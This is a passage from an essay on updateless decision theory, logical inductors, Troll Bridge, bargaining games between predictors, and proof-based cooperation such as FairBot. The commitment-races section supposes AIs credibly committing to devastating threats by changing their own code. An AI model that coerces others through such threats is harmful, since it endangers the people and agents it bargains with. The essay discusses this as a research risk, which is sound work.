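Paul Christiano remarked that Demski's procedure seemed very close to UDT2, and asked whether it got any problem right that UDT2 got wrong. Demski didn't think so, but he saw an advantage in being able to define his procedure precisely. He also described it as "mostly updateless", with f determining how much the agent knows when it chooses.

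### Two predictors in Drescher's problem

In LaVictoire's analysis of agent simulates predictor, the agent and the predictor differed in their axioms and in how long they could search. With logical inductors, only time matters, because an inductor that runs for long enough comes to rely on the results of stronger axioms. The agent runs its inductor to day n and the predictor runs its own to an earlier day, g(n), so the agent can work out the predictor's forecast before acting.

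Suppose that n is 1,000,000, g(n) is 1,000 and f(n) is 20. (The guarantees hold only for large enough n, so these numbers just illustrate the order of events.)

- By day 20, the agent's experiments with policies have shown that one-boxing programs tend to find a full box. It doesn't yet know this predictor's forecast, and it chooses a one-boxing program.
- By day 1,000, the predictor has had time to repeat the agent's day-20 calculation. She sees which program it chose and fills the box.
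- By day 1,000,000, the agent can calculate that the box is full. An agent that chose its action now would take both boxes, but the program it chose on day 20 takes one.

Demski considers two kinds of predictor. The first fills the box if she is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take one box. The agent's best policy is to take both boxes slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, at random moments that she can't foresee. If it takes both boxes 4 per cent of the time, it gets $1,000,000 every time and an extra $1,000 in those 4 per cent of cases, or $1,000,040 on average. The most it can gain over an agent that always takes one box is about $50 on average.

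The second predictor puts in an amount proportional to her confidence. Let q be the probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose that her confidence is also q. The average payoff is

1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000 + 999,000 × q

This is highest when q is 1, so the agent always takes one box. The predictor won't match q exactly in any given problem, but if the agent settles on one choice, she eventually learns to forecast it correctly.

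A comment under *Predictable Exploration* argues that an agent that searches for proofs probably couldn't do the same by choosing after a short search. The agent would need to stop early enough that the predictor can prove what it does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are sound. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own soundness, so it is unlikely that any moment meets both conditions. An inductor only needs to have come to expect that the predictor's reasoning is sound, not to prove it, so a suitable moment quite likely exists.

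### A mugging decided by a digit of pi

In counterfactual mugging, Omega could replace the coin toss with a *logical coin*, a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't worked out yet, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. If the digit is even, Omega asks for the $100, and if it is odd, Omega pays the $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $100.

Suppose the digit is even. By day n the agent has calculated it, and nothing it does can earn the $10,000. But on day f(n) the inductor still assigned a probability of one half to each case. Given those probabilities, paying was the better policy, just as it is before the toss of an ordinary coin. The agent chose that policy, so on day n it pays the $100.

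If the early inductor gives probability r to an odd digit, paying is better when 10,000 × r is more than 100 × (1 − r), which means r is above about 1 per cent. So the agent pays even if the inductor has some information about the digit, as long as it gives an even digit a probability below about 99 per cent.

If the digit is easier to compute, the agent might know it by day f(n) and refuse to pay. One can always choose a function f that grows more slowly, so that the agent decides before it knows the digit. Demski thinks this solution has a real drawback. The easier the fact, the stranger the possibilities the agent has to take seriously in order to pay. An ordinary coin could at least have landed the other way, but here the agent pays for the sake of a case in which pi has a different digit. With a slow enough f, it would also pay for the sake of a case in which some simple arithmetic comes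 out differently.

Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look out for muggings at the start and decide then what to do, or commit itself to ignoring the coin. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging. He also didn't think that information divides neatly into what the agent should ignore and what it should use. Choosing a policy handles both kinds, because a program can respond to each fact in whatever way seems best.

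### Blackmail and flowers

Demski's agent refuses to pay in evidential blackmail for the same reason UDT1 does. On day f(n), it can see that its policy affects in which cases the message arrives but not how likely the disaster is.

In the next case, the agent's policy determines whether it exists. A programmer builds an agent to plant flowers, but gives it an arbitrary utility function unrelated to flowers. She examines the code and runs it only if she can predict that it will plant them. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but by less than never existing would. Suppose existing is worth 10, planting reduces that by 1, and not existing is worth 0. A policy of planting is then worth 9, and a policy of not planting is worth 0 because she never runs the agent. But once the agent is running, it could get 10 by not planting.

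This is much like Drescher's problem, with existence in place of the million dollars. The agent plants flowers if, on day f(n), it doesn't yet know whether its creator decided to run it. Keeping the agent from knowing this is harder than keeping it from knowing what is in a box. If the inductor starts with axioms about the agent, or receives data from the agent's senses, it may infer that the agent exists before the agent has chosen a policy. A slower-growing f doesn't help if the inductor has that information from the start.

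### Troll Bridge

Demski's procedure appears to fail on *Troll Bridge*, a problem that Sam Eisenstat devised. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. For Demski's agent, the bad reason is exploration. The payoffs are:

| What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Stays on its side | 5 |
| Crosses because crossing looks best | 10 |
| Crosses as an experiment | 0 |

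An agent that starts out thinking the bridge is dangerous will cross only as an experiment. The troll blows up the bridge each time, which seems to confirm the belief. This could happen to any learner that explores. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning will keep crossing and keep getting 10 if it starts out optimistic, but optimism isn't enough for an agent that reasons about itself.

Let A be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows, for any large enough n:

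1. Suppose that by day f(n) the theorem prover has proved A.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. Either it is exploring, or the program it judged best told it to cross.
3. The best program can't have told it to cross. The inductor's prices respect what the prover has proved, so crossing looks worth 0 and staying looks worth 5.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
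5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if the agent crosses, it gets 0, which is A. So if A has a proof, A is true.

The agent can go through these steps itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if A is provable, then A" also proves A. The prover therefore eventually proves A without the supposition in step 1. From then on the agent crosses only when it explores, and A is true only because the agent accepted the proof of it.

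According to *Troll Bridge*, Demski's longer account of the problem, an agent that uses a logical inductor can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. Demski states this result without proving it.

Demski hadn't checked in detail the argument as it applies to his own procedure, and Christiano didn't believe it. Christiano thought it needed great care with Löb's theorem and with what counts as "large enough", and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's money traded to make the agent cross. Demski replied that this trader loses its influence at once if the inductor raises a statement's price to $1 as soon as the prover proves it. If the price only rises quickly, he expected much the same result but said the difference might block the argument. Löb's theorem, in its usual form, is also about proofs of any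 length, while the prover has found only a limited number by day f(n). The failure therefore looks likely but not certain.

A slower f only delays the agent's failure on the bridge. The argument about the bridge is the same in every problem, so as long as f keeps growing, the prover will eventually have found it by day f(n). If f stopped growing, the agent might never find the proof, but its early beliefs would never improve either. In the mugging, by contrast, Omega can use a more distant digit in each new problem, so the digit can remain unknown on day f(n) however large n becomes.

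In the original version of the problem, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. One reader thought that refusing to cross was perfectly sane there, since an agent that acts only on proof can't prove its own axioms consistent. That defence is weaker for an agent that can weigh probabilities. In another version, staying is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 10, and being blown up is worth minus one millionth. The agent still doesn't cross, because it has become certain that the bridge would blow up, not because it is cautious about a small risk.

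Demski compares this with judging a chess move. A player who asks what would follow from a move shouldn't start by thinking "I would have to be mad to play that, so the rest of my game would be terrible". Otherwise he might avoid a good move only because it looks mad, and it might look mad only because he avoids it. This seems right, but as Demski admits, it shows only that the agent has a bad reason for expecting an explosion. It doesn't supply a better way of reasoning that gets the agent across.

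The agent can't stop exploring either, because without exploration a rich trader could persuade it that the $10 is worthless. *Troll Bridge* leaves open whether a full account of logical counterfactuals will remove the need for exploration, or whether the problem is too hard and agents that reason about themselves will always be vulnerable to this kind of argument.

### How early is early enough?

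The successes all depend on f. The agent must choose its policy after its beliefs have become reasonable, but before it learns the forecast, the digit or the fact that it exists. The procedure doesn't identify this moment, and such a moment may not exist. For example, an agent might learn an easy digit of pi long before it has sensible beliefs about Omega.

Richard Ngo suggested repeating the step. The agent would first run the inductor to day f(f(n)) and use those prices to decide how to use the prices on day f(n), which in turn would determine how it acts on day n. In the example with n = 1,000,000, f(n) is about 20 and f(f(n)) is about 4. The day-4 prices could protect the agent from something it learns between day 4 and day 20. But every later decision would depend on those prices, and there is little reason to think they would be any good.

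Demski replied that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. An agent that sets aside too many could give control to beings that people don't think exist, such as one that would be real only if arithmetic were different, while an agent that sets aside too few could miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does. Martín Soto added that extra stages can help in particular cases but don't settle how fast f should grow. *Predictable Exploration* had already raised the same difficulty, since however many stages there are, somebody has to choose the earliest one to trust.

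Demski expected that the agent would often keep its policy. If replacing its program with another, similarly fast one looked advantageous, the current program could instead use the inductor to predict what the other would do, and do that. But this works only if the agent has chosen a program that makes such predictions. The agent fixes its policy on day f(n), and Demski would have preferred one that could continue evaluating policies without wanting to undo its earlier choices.

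Demski did draw one philosophical lesson from the procedure. The designer of a decision problem can see how the outcome varies with the agent by putting different agents into it. The agent is inside the problem and can't do this, but it can partly recover the designer's view by going back to an early day, when its choice and everything that depends on it were still open. Different days give different views of the problem. He thinks none of them is the *correct* account of what would happen if the agent acted differently, though some have most of the properties one would want.

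Even so, he called the whole construction "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". He thought it worth publishing because it solved more problems at once than any other trick he knew. That assessment seems fair for the results on boxes, muggings and blackmail. In each case, someone who already knows which fact the agent should set aside can choose a suitable f, but the agent cannot work out f for itself.

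## Games between players who predict each other

Most of the predictors so far followed a fixed rule. Newcomb's predictor, for example, has no stake in how many boxes the agent takes. A predictor with her own goals can choose her action by predicting how the agent will react, and the agent can do the same.

### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that Slepnev devised. It is a version of the bargaining problem that Dai saw behind *agent simulates predictor*. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about UDT except that it predicts people very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. They do so, and she gets $9 while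 the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the better predictor.

The agent writes 1, its best reply to the human's 9, and earns $1. It would get nothing by writing 0, or by writing a higher number and taking the total above 10. The human doesn't ask for 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

To get more, the agent would need a policy of refusing. For example, it could write 5 against anyone who writes more than 5, and otherwise bring the total up to 10. A human who foresaw this would get nothing for a 9 and $5 for a 5, so she would write 5. Let s be the probability that the human foresees the agent's policy and responds to it, and suppose that otherwise she writes 9. The agent's average payoffs are:

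- refusing: 5 × s
- giving in: 1

Refusing is better when s is more than one fifth. The agent doesn't have to refuse every time. If it gives in to a 9 slightly less than five-ninths of the time, writing 9 earns the human slightly less than $5 on average, and the agent still makes an average of about 55 cents from humans who write 9 regardless.

Standard UDT never makes this comparison because it calculates the human's number first and then treats it as fixed, which is also why it takes both boxes in Drescher's problem. In effect, s is zero. To refuse, the agent would need *logical updatelessness*, the ability to judge policies as though it hadn't yet done the calculation.

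Even a logically updateless agent might do best to give in to this human, because she is relying on something she once heard about UDT and would write 9 against any agent with the same reputation. Refusing can deter only people who find out about the refusal.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), a post by the forum member Gram_Stone, reduces the game to the numbers 0 to 3, where the interesting choices are 1 and 2. Writing 1 earns the human $1 whichever of the two the agent writes. Writing 2 earns her $2 if the agent writes 1, and nothing if it also writes 2. If the agent predicts her choice correctly with probability p and plays its best reply to that prediction, writing 2 earns her an average of 2p dollars. She should therefore write 2 if p is greater than 1/2.

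One reader observed that the result would be the same if one player showed their number and left the room before the other chose. The human doesn't need to show anything, because the agent calculates her number. Another reader pointed out that the game is closer to chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who knows the other will be greedy does better by being modest.

### Chicken

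In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The amounts here are only an example.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | $0 each | A loses $10, B wins $10 |
| A goes straight | A wins $10, B loses $10 | Each loses $100 |

In Chicken, each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Suppose B works out A's policy and plays the best reply to it. If A is updateless, it can adopt the policy of going straight no matter what. B then swerves, because swerving loses $10 and crashing loses $100. Demski notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that an updateless agent can bully players who update, and can also commit to ignoring bullies.

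The policy is a gamble on what kind of player B is. Let r be the probability that B reacts to A's policy, and suppose that otherwise B goes straight regardless. A's average payoffs are:

- going straight: 10 × r − 100 × (1 − r) = 110 × r − 100
- swerving: −10, because B goes straight in either case

Going straight is better when r is more than 9/11, or about 82 per cent.

A player who can rely on being simulated reverses this advantage. In the discussion under Demski's post, one commenter doubted that anyone could exploit UDT like this. UDT swerves for a madman who never swerves. But if a clever opponent becomes a madman *because* UDT swerves for madmen, UDT's choice also affects his reasoning for becoming one. UDT could deter him by being willing to crash. Another commenter replied that this requires logical updatelessness, which UDT doesn't have.

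The first commenter then defined the agent exactly. For each action, the agent looks for the highest payoff it can prove the action guarantees, and it takes the action with the best guarantee. With the payoffs above, swerving loses at most $10. Going straight could lose $100, so it swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will swerve if the agent goes straight. When two of these agents play each other, both swerve. Against a driver whose rule is to swerve whenever the agent goes straight, the agent finds such a proof and goes straight.

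If this agent has enough computing power to simulate its human opponent, the second commenter would go straight, because the agent would discover this and find swerving the better option. The first commenter agreed, but added that the human has to trust the agent's axioms. If they were inconsistent, the agent might "prove" that the human swerves and drive straight into him. A human who does trust the axioms can predict the agent better than it can predict itself. The predictor had the same advantage in LaVictoire's second case, where her axioms were stronger than the agent's.

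### Two updateless players

When both players are updateless, each tries to settle its policy before considering the other's, so the other has to adapt. Demski compares this to two people writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. If both drivers write "go straight no matter what", each loses $100. If both players in the number game write 6, they get nothing.

Chicken has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises, one for each driver who might swerve. The number game has at least eleven, one for each way of making 10. *Equilibrium selection* is the problem of how the players come to play the same one. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't help, because it assumes the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in.

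Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium rely on the players repeating the game, in reality or in imagination, and adjusting to one another. For example, a driver who updates might learn that the other driver usually goes straight. As Demski notes, UDT has far less information about what the other player will do, because it chooses its policy without consulting any such experience.

UDT1.1 lets copies of the same agent coordinate because they share a prior and therefore pick the same policy. Two unrelated agents have no reason to share a prior. People often have similar expectations because they have learned from the same world, but an updateless agent sets that learning aside.

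Repetition doesn't solve the problem either. The *folk theorem* of game theory shows, roughly, that patient players who repeat a game indefinitely can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on them, because they can punish anyone who departs from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the discussion of UDT2, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets $0. When this game is repeated, the players could always cooperate, but they could also end up in an equilibrium where B always cooperates and A defects every other round, so A averages $3.50 and B $1.50. B accepts this because A would otherwise defect in every later round, leaving B with at most $1 a round. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium too. Learning therefore makes cooperation possible, but the players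 could also settle into one of many worse equilibria.

In comments on Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy sketched a process for choosing among equilibria. Each agent starts by demanding the best payoff the game offers and gradually lowers its demand, until some group of agents can secure what its members demand. Two very similar agents would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that lowers its demand more slowly gets a larger share, but two agents that are too different may defect. The outcome also depends on the agents' priors, which Kosoy considers subjective. Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy described the work as half-baked and corrected some of her earlier claims about it.

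### The race to commit

A driver can win at chicken by being the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window, where the other driver can see it. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can get into similar races to commit first. These agents tend to give in to credible threats, and to threaten anyone who is likely to give in, so whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

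"First" here refers to the order in which the players learn about each other, not to clock time. In the number game, the human moves first even if she writes her number an hour after the agent writes its own, because the agent has already worked out her number and adapted to it.

As Dai feared with UDT2, the race pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough, so they may make incompatible commitments before they know of each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have different ideas of what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, two standard rules for dividing a gain. Suppose that A and B can split $10, that B can't receive more than $6, and that both get nothing if they fail to agree. If each values money linearly, the Nash solution gives them $5 each. The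 Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, so A receives $6.25 and B receives $3.75. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and B on the Nash split, their demands add up to $11.25, which is more than they have to divide.

- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two players' gains, so each gets $5.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. A could get $10 and B could get $6, so A gets $6.25 and B gets $3.75.

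If B insists on the first rule and A on the second, they demand $11.25 between them, and each considers the other a bully.

Kokotajlo argues that an AI could make devastating commitments just by changing its code, and could make them credible more easily than a person can, so the danger may be greater than the rarity of costly threats among people might suggest. He wasn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he says he is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything.

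One proposed remedy is to commit before simulating the other player. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) relied on this idea, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the scheme might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Refusing to simulate the other player protects against their threats, but if both players refuse, each must again choose without knowing the other's choice.

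### Cooperation by proof

Players who can read each other's source code have another option in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the 1980s, two authors independently described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and no opponent can exploit it. But two such programs defect against each other if their code differs even trivially, as with Dai's program K.

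*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it seems they could equally well both cooperate or both defect.

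Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Then each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates.
2. By its own code, each FairBot therefore cooperates, so P is true.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5, but here it helps the players. The result depends on which proof the programs look for. By the same argument, two programs would both defect if each were written to cooperate unless it could prove that the other defects.

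The two FairBots can cooperate even if their code and axioms differ, as long as their systems have enough in common to carry out the argument. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. Two copies of it cooperate if the limit is high enough, but if the limit is too low, they find no proof and defect.

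FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning $3 when it could have earned $4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this by adding a second condition for cooperation, that the opponent provably defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot earns $4 against the unconditional cooperator, but still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. The second condition has to be proved in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against an unconditional defector when PA has no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists.

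Programs with different designs can also cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It and FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot provably cooperates, that statement is provable too, so the other program cooperates. If the other program provably cooperates, FairBot cooperates too. Löb's theorem then applies as before.

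These results require each player to see the other's code, have enough time to find the proof, and rely on sound axioms. Somebody also has to choose a program like FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify, and treats the choice of program as a game of its own. Two FairBots with a high enough limit are an equilibrium of that game, because neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

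Demski compares calculating what these programs do to playing a repeated game, in which a statement counts as provable for as long as it has held in every earlier round. FairBot then behaves like *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again. Grim trigger is one of the punishments used to prove the folk theorem, so proofs don't remove the need to select an equilibrium.

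The need is greater in the number game, where there are many ways to share the money. One possible program writes 5 if it can prove that the other player writes at most 5, and otherwise writes 10. Two copies of this program get $5 each, by the same argument as for FairBot. But it could also face a program that writes 6 if it can prove that the other player writes at most 4, and otherwise writes 10. The first program never writes less than 5 and the second never writes less than 6, so neither finds the proof it needs, and both write 10 and get nothing.

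Analysing an opponent's code is also hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents safely instead. Simulation can sustain cooperation too, if each program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

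### A few causal reasoners among many UDT agents

Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* includes a puzzle about a population of mostly UDT agents and a few causal reasoners, in which nobody can tell which are which. Randomly chosen pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The causal reasoners always defect. Each UDT agent treats its choice as determining what all the UDT agents do.

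Let c be the share of causal reasoners in a large population, with the same payoffs as before. If the UDT agents cooperate, the average payoffs are:

- a UDT agent: 3 × (1 − c)
- a causal reasoner: 4 × (1 − c) + 1 × c = 4 − 3 × c

If the UDT agents defect, everybody gets $1. UDT agents cooperate as long as c, the proportion of causal reasoners, is less than two thirds, because cooperating then earns them more than $1 on average. With 1 per cent causal reasoners, a UDT agent averages $2.97 and a causal reasoner $3.97. As long as the UDT agents cooperate, causal reasoners average $1 more than they do, whatever the value of c.

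This is awkward for UDT because one of the main arguments for it is that its followers end up richer. A causal reasoner in this population has good reason not to become more like a UDT agent.

One reader thought the puzzle was about group size. If two groups each choose the strategy that maximises their own average, the smaller group can do better by defecting while the larger one cooperates. Dai objected that the situation isn't symmetrical, because a lone UDT agent among causal reasoners does no better than they do. The reader answered that it becomes symmetrical if both groups can coordinate internally and each cares only about its own members. Dai doubted that this describes UDT agents, which would exploit one another if they could do so without consequences for themselves.

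Kosoy replied that no strategy is best against every opponent. Any sensible theory swerves when it plays chicken against a rock marked "straight". If an ideal theory prescribed a unique outcome for every game, then in chicken against itself it would have to treat both drivers alike, for example by tossing a shared coin to decide who swerves. The rock does better against this theory than the theory does against itself, because the theory always swerves against the rock. Slepnev had made a similar point in the comments on Demski's post. Another commenter there noted that for any proof-based strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one can write a program that tries to defect against exactly that strategy.

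Dai didn't think the rock raised the same puzzle, because a rock is not a decision theory. Kosoy's argument still shows that doing worse than somebody else in one population isn't enough to refute UDT. But it also means that UDT's supporters can't promise that its followers will always do best, and it gives the causal reasoner no reason to switch to UDT. The UDT agents have no reason to switch either, because one that considered becoming a causal reasoner would conclude that the others would do the same, leaving everyone with $1.

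## How much the chooser of the policy should know

An agent using UDT1 or UDT1.1 evaluates its options with the probabilities it held before it observed anything, while one using UDT2 relies on whatever it has worked out by the time it stops thinking. In a puzzle, whoever writes it supplies the prior. For Newcomb's problem, the description can serve as the prior. Counterfactual mugging takes more work, because the coin has already landed heads and somebody has to construct a prior in which it could still land either way.

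Nobody specifies the prior for an agent in the real world. Demski pointed out in 2024 that such an agent would need to have learned a lot before it could recognise a counterfactual mugging. But UDT sends it back to the prior it had before it learned any of this, and that prior may contain much more than Omega and a coin.

### The same coin every week

Demski tested the starting point by repeating the mugging. The agent pays Omega $100 because the coin landed heads. A week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week in which it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads.

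The prior still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, so paying in any given week adds $4,950 to the average payoff, as in the one-off mugging. UDT therefore pays every time. After 100 weeks the agent has given away $10,000, and it has known for nearly two years that the coin landed heads. In the tails world it would have received $1,000,000 by then, which is why the policy looked good at the start.

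Demski expected many people who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week. Dai thought UDT's behaviour here was fine. Another reader compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and the arithmetic is the same. Demski later conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his doubts. It still shows how demanding UDT is, since no amount of time or evidence releases the agent from the deal.

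### The same digit every week

Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the money because the digit is even. Unlike UDT2, UDT1 and UDT1.1 stop paying once the mathematical intuition module calculates the digit, because they are updateless only about observations.

Demski's agent, which uses a logical inductor and chooses its policy for problem n on an early day f(n), pays for longer. But f(n) keeps growing while the digit stays the same, so the agent eventually knows the digit when it chooses, and stops paying. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, each week is a new problem, and the inductor learns the digit on day 20, the agent stops paying after about a million weeks, or 20,000 years. An agent that always chose its policy on the same early day would never stop paying.

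One reader would always pay when the bet depends on a coin but never when it depends on a digit, because a different digit would conflict with other things we know. Ngo made a related point by comparing a distant digit with the infinitude of primes. Somebody could be wrong about the digit and right about nearly everything else, but it is much harder to say what an agent would believe if it thought there were only finitely many primes, since so much other mathematics would have to change. Before paying, the agent would want to know exactly which altered version of itself Omega had in mind.

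### Learning or keeping the original weights

Demski's stronger example, *Lizard World*, works like No-mega, the rival who pays agents for refusing Omega. It is an imaginary place whose inhabitants admire updating, so they pay any agent whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Let w be the prior probability of ending up in Lizard World and L the reward. UDT refuses Omega on Earth when

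w × L > (1 − w) × 4,950

If w is one in a million and the reward is $10 billion, the left side is $10,000, so an agent using UDT refuses. The lizards could just as well reward some other behaviour on Earth, and the agent would adopt it.

Dai objected that an updating agent can make the same kind of mistake. It might go without apples all its life because it believes a non-intervening God will reward it after death. Demski answered that evidence can at least change how likely an updating agent thinks this reward is, whereas w stays the same even when the updateless agent has proof that it lives on Earth. Another reader expected that worlds that reward a behaviour and worlds that punish it would cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but still thought that with a broad prior, imaginary worlds would often outweigh what the agent knows about its own world.

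He proposed a condition called *Eventual Learning*. The agent follows UDT but judges policies with beliefs that lag behind its current ones, and every fact it learns must eventually enter the lagging beliefs. If the lag is a year, the agent pays Omega for about a year, $5,200 in total, and then stops. It also stops obeying the lizards a year after it learns that it lives on Earth. If Omega instead tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because each toss is too recent to have entered the lagging beliefs.

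The condition lowers the agent's expected winnings. Before the toss, the agent expects to gain $4,950 from every week in which it would pay, so it would like to bind itself to go on paying after the first year. Demski imagines a critic who adds that UDT gives up money in one branch only when it has a good reason to. He replies that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good.

*Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), a LessWrong entry that Demski edits, gives this family of compromises its name and describes it as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author introduced the idea in 2023. In their version, the agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had not considered, or when it changes its mind about how to set priors.

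A different compromise has the two branches bargain. Suppose the agent starts with $500, Omega will make five visits, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds instead of the average. If it pays k times, the product is

(500 + 10,000 × k) × (500 − 100 × k)

This is 4,200,000 for one payment, 6,150,000 for two and 6,100,000 for three, so the agent pays twice and then refuses. Demski offers this only as a toy calculation. He says the agent in the heads branch has no obvious motive to bargain, since it only loses.

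### Ignoring what one has seen and what one has worked out

Ignoring an observation has a fairly clear meaning, because the agent had a list of possible inputs and a probability for each before any input arrived.

The results of a calculation are harder to set aside, because the agent has to calculate in order to judge a policy. It couldn't discover that one-boxing leads to a full box if it ignored everything it worked out, but using everything would mean also using the forecast or the digit. So it has to use some results and ignore others, and unlike observations, results aren't already marked as something to ignore. Thinking for longer changes the agent's probabilities much as an observation does, so even choosing a policy carefully involves a kind of updating.

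The predictor has a similar difficulty. Martín Soto explains it in a 2023 draft, quoted in a comment on the forum post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. Omega can tell a simulated agent that a coin landed tails, and nothing in the simulation will contradict it. But if Omega tells the agent that an even digit is odd, the agent can work out the digit in its head and notice the lie. To prevent this, Omega would have to falsify the part of the agent's thinking that does the calculation, and nobody has a principled way to pick out that part.

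The post's author suggested treating a mathematical conclusion as one more experience, which might be mistaken. The agent could then pay for the sake of a world in which it had miscalculated. The commenter replied that this requires the agent to imagine itself malfunctioning, and a malfunctioning agent is a poor model of how it would behave if the digit really were different. The suggestion also doesn't help when the agent has checked its calculation many times.

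Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use another mugging to show what they would like an agent to do with its calculations. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely in the prior, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses first. It asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. Suppose the agent sees ten heads in a row, which makes the probability of another head 11/12. There are two versions:

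- Omega forecasts what the agent would do after seeing these ten heads. Paying is then worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, so UDT1.1 refuses.
- Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice, and pays the $100 with the overall probability that the agent would have given up the $10. UDT1.1 then pays whatever it sees. Being willing to pay after some particular run of tosses adds $50 to the average for each unit of that run's probability, and costs at most $10.

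UDT1.1 thus acts as though it had learned from the practice tosses when Omega's forecast takes them into account, and ignores them otherwise. An agent that treated its calculations the same way could start with poor beliefs and still benefit from thinking. It would ignore a result only when someone's forecast gave it a reason to.

To do this, the agent needs a list of the results it might reach. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport suggest using its complete state of belief as the input, so that a policy specifies an action for every such state. But on any given day a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those prices would be far longer than any statement it has priced. The inductor therefore assigns no probabilities to its possible future states of belief. Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished method that adds rules for very long statements, so that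 each change in the prices counts as ordinary updating on an observation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conjecture that this and a few further rules would make a version of UDT1 possible, but they don't prove it.

### Would the agent keep its own rule?

An agent that can rewrite its code might not stay updateless. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so they repeat over time. They divide an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. An earlier moment *trusts* a later one if it wouldn't choose to make any of a given set of modifications to it. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

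In the paper's model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to give certain answers to certain inputs. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. Every policy that includes self-modification has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

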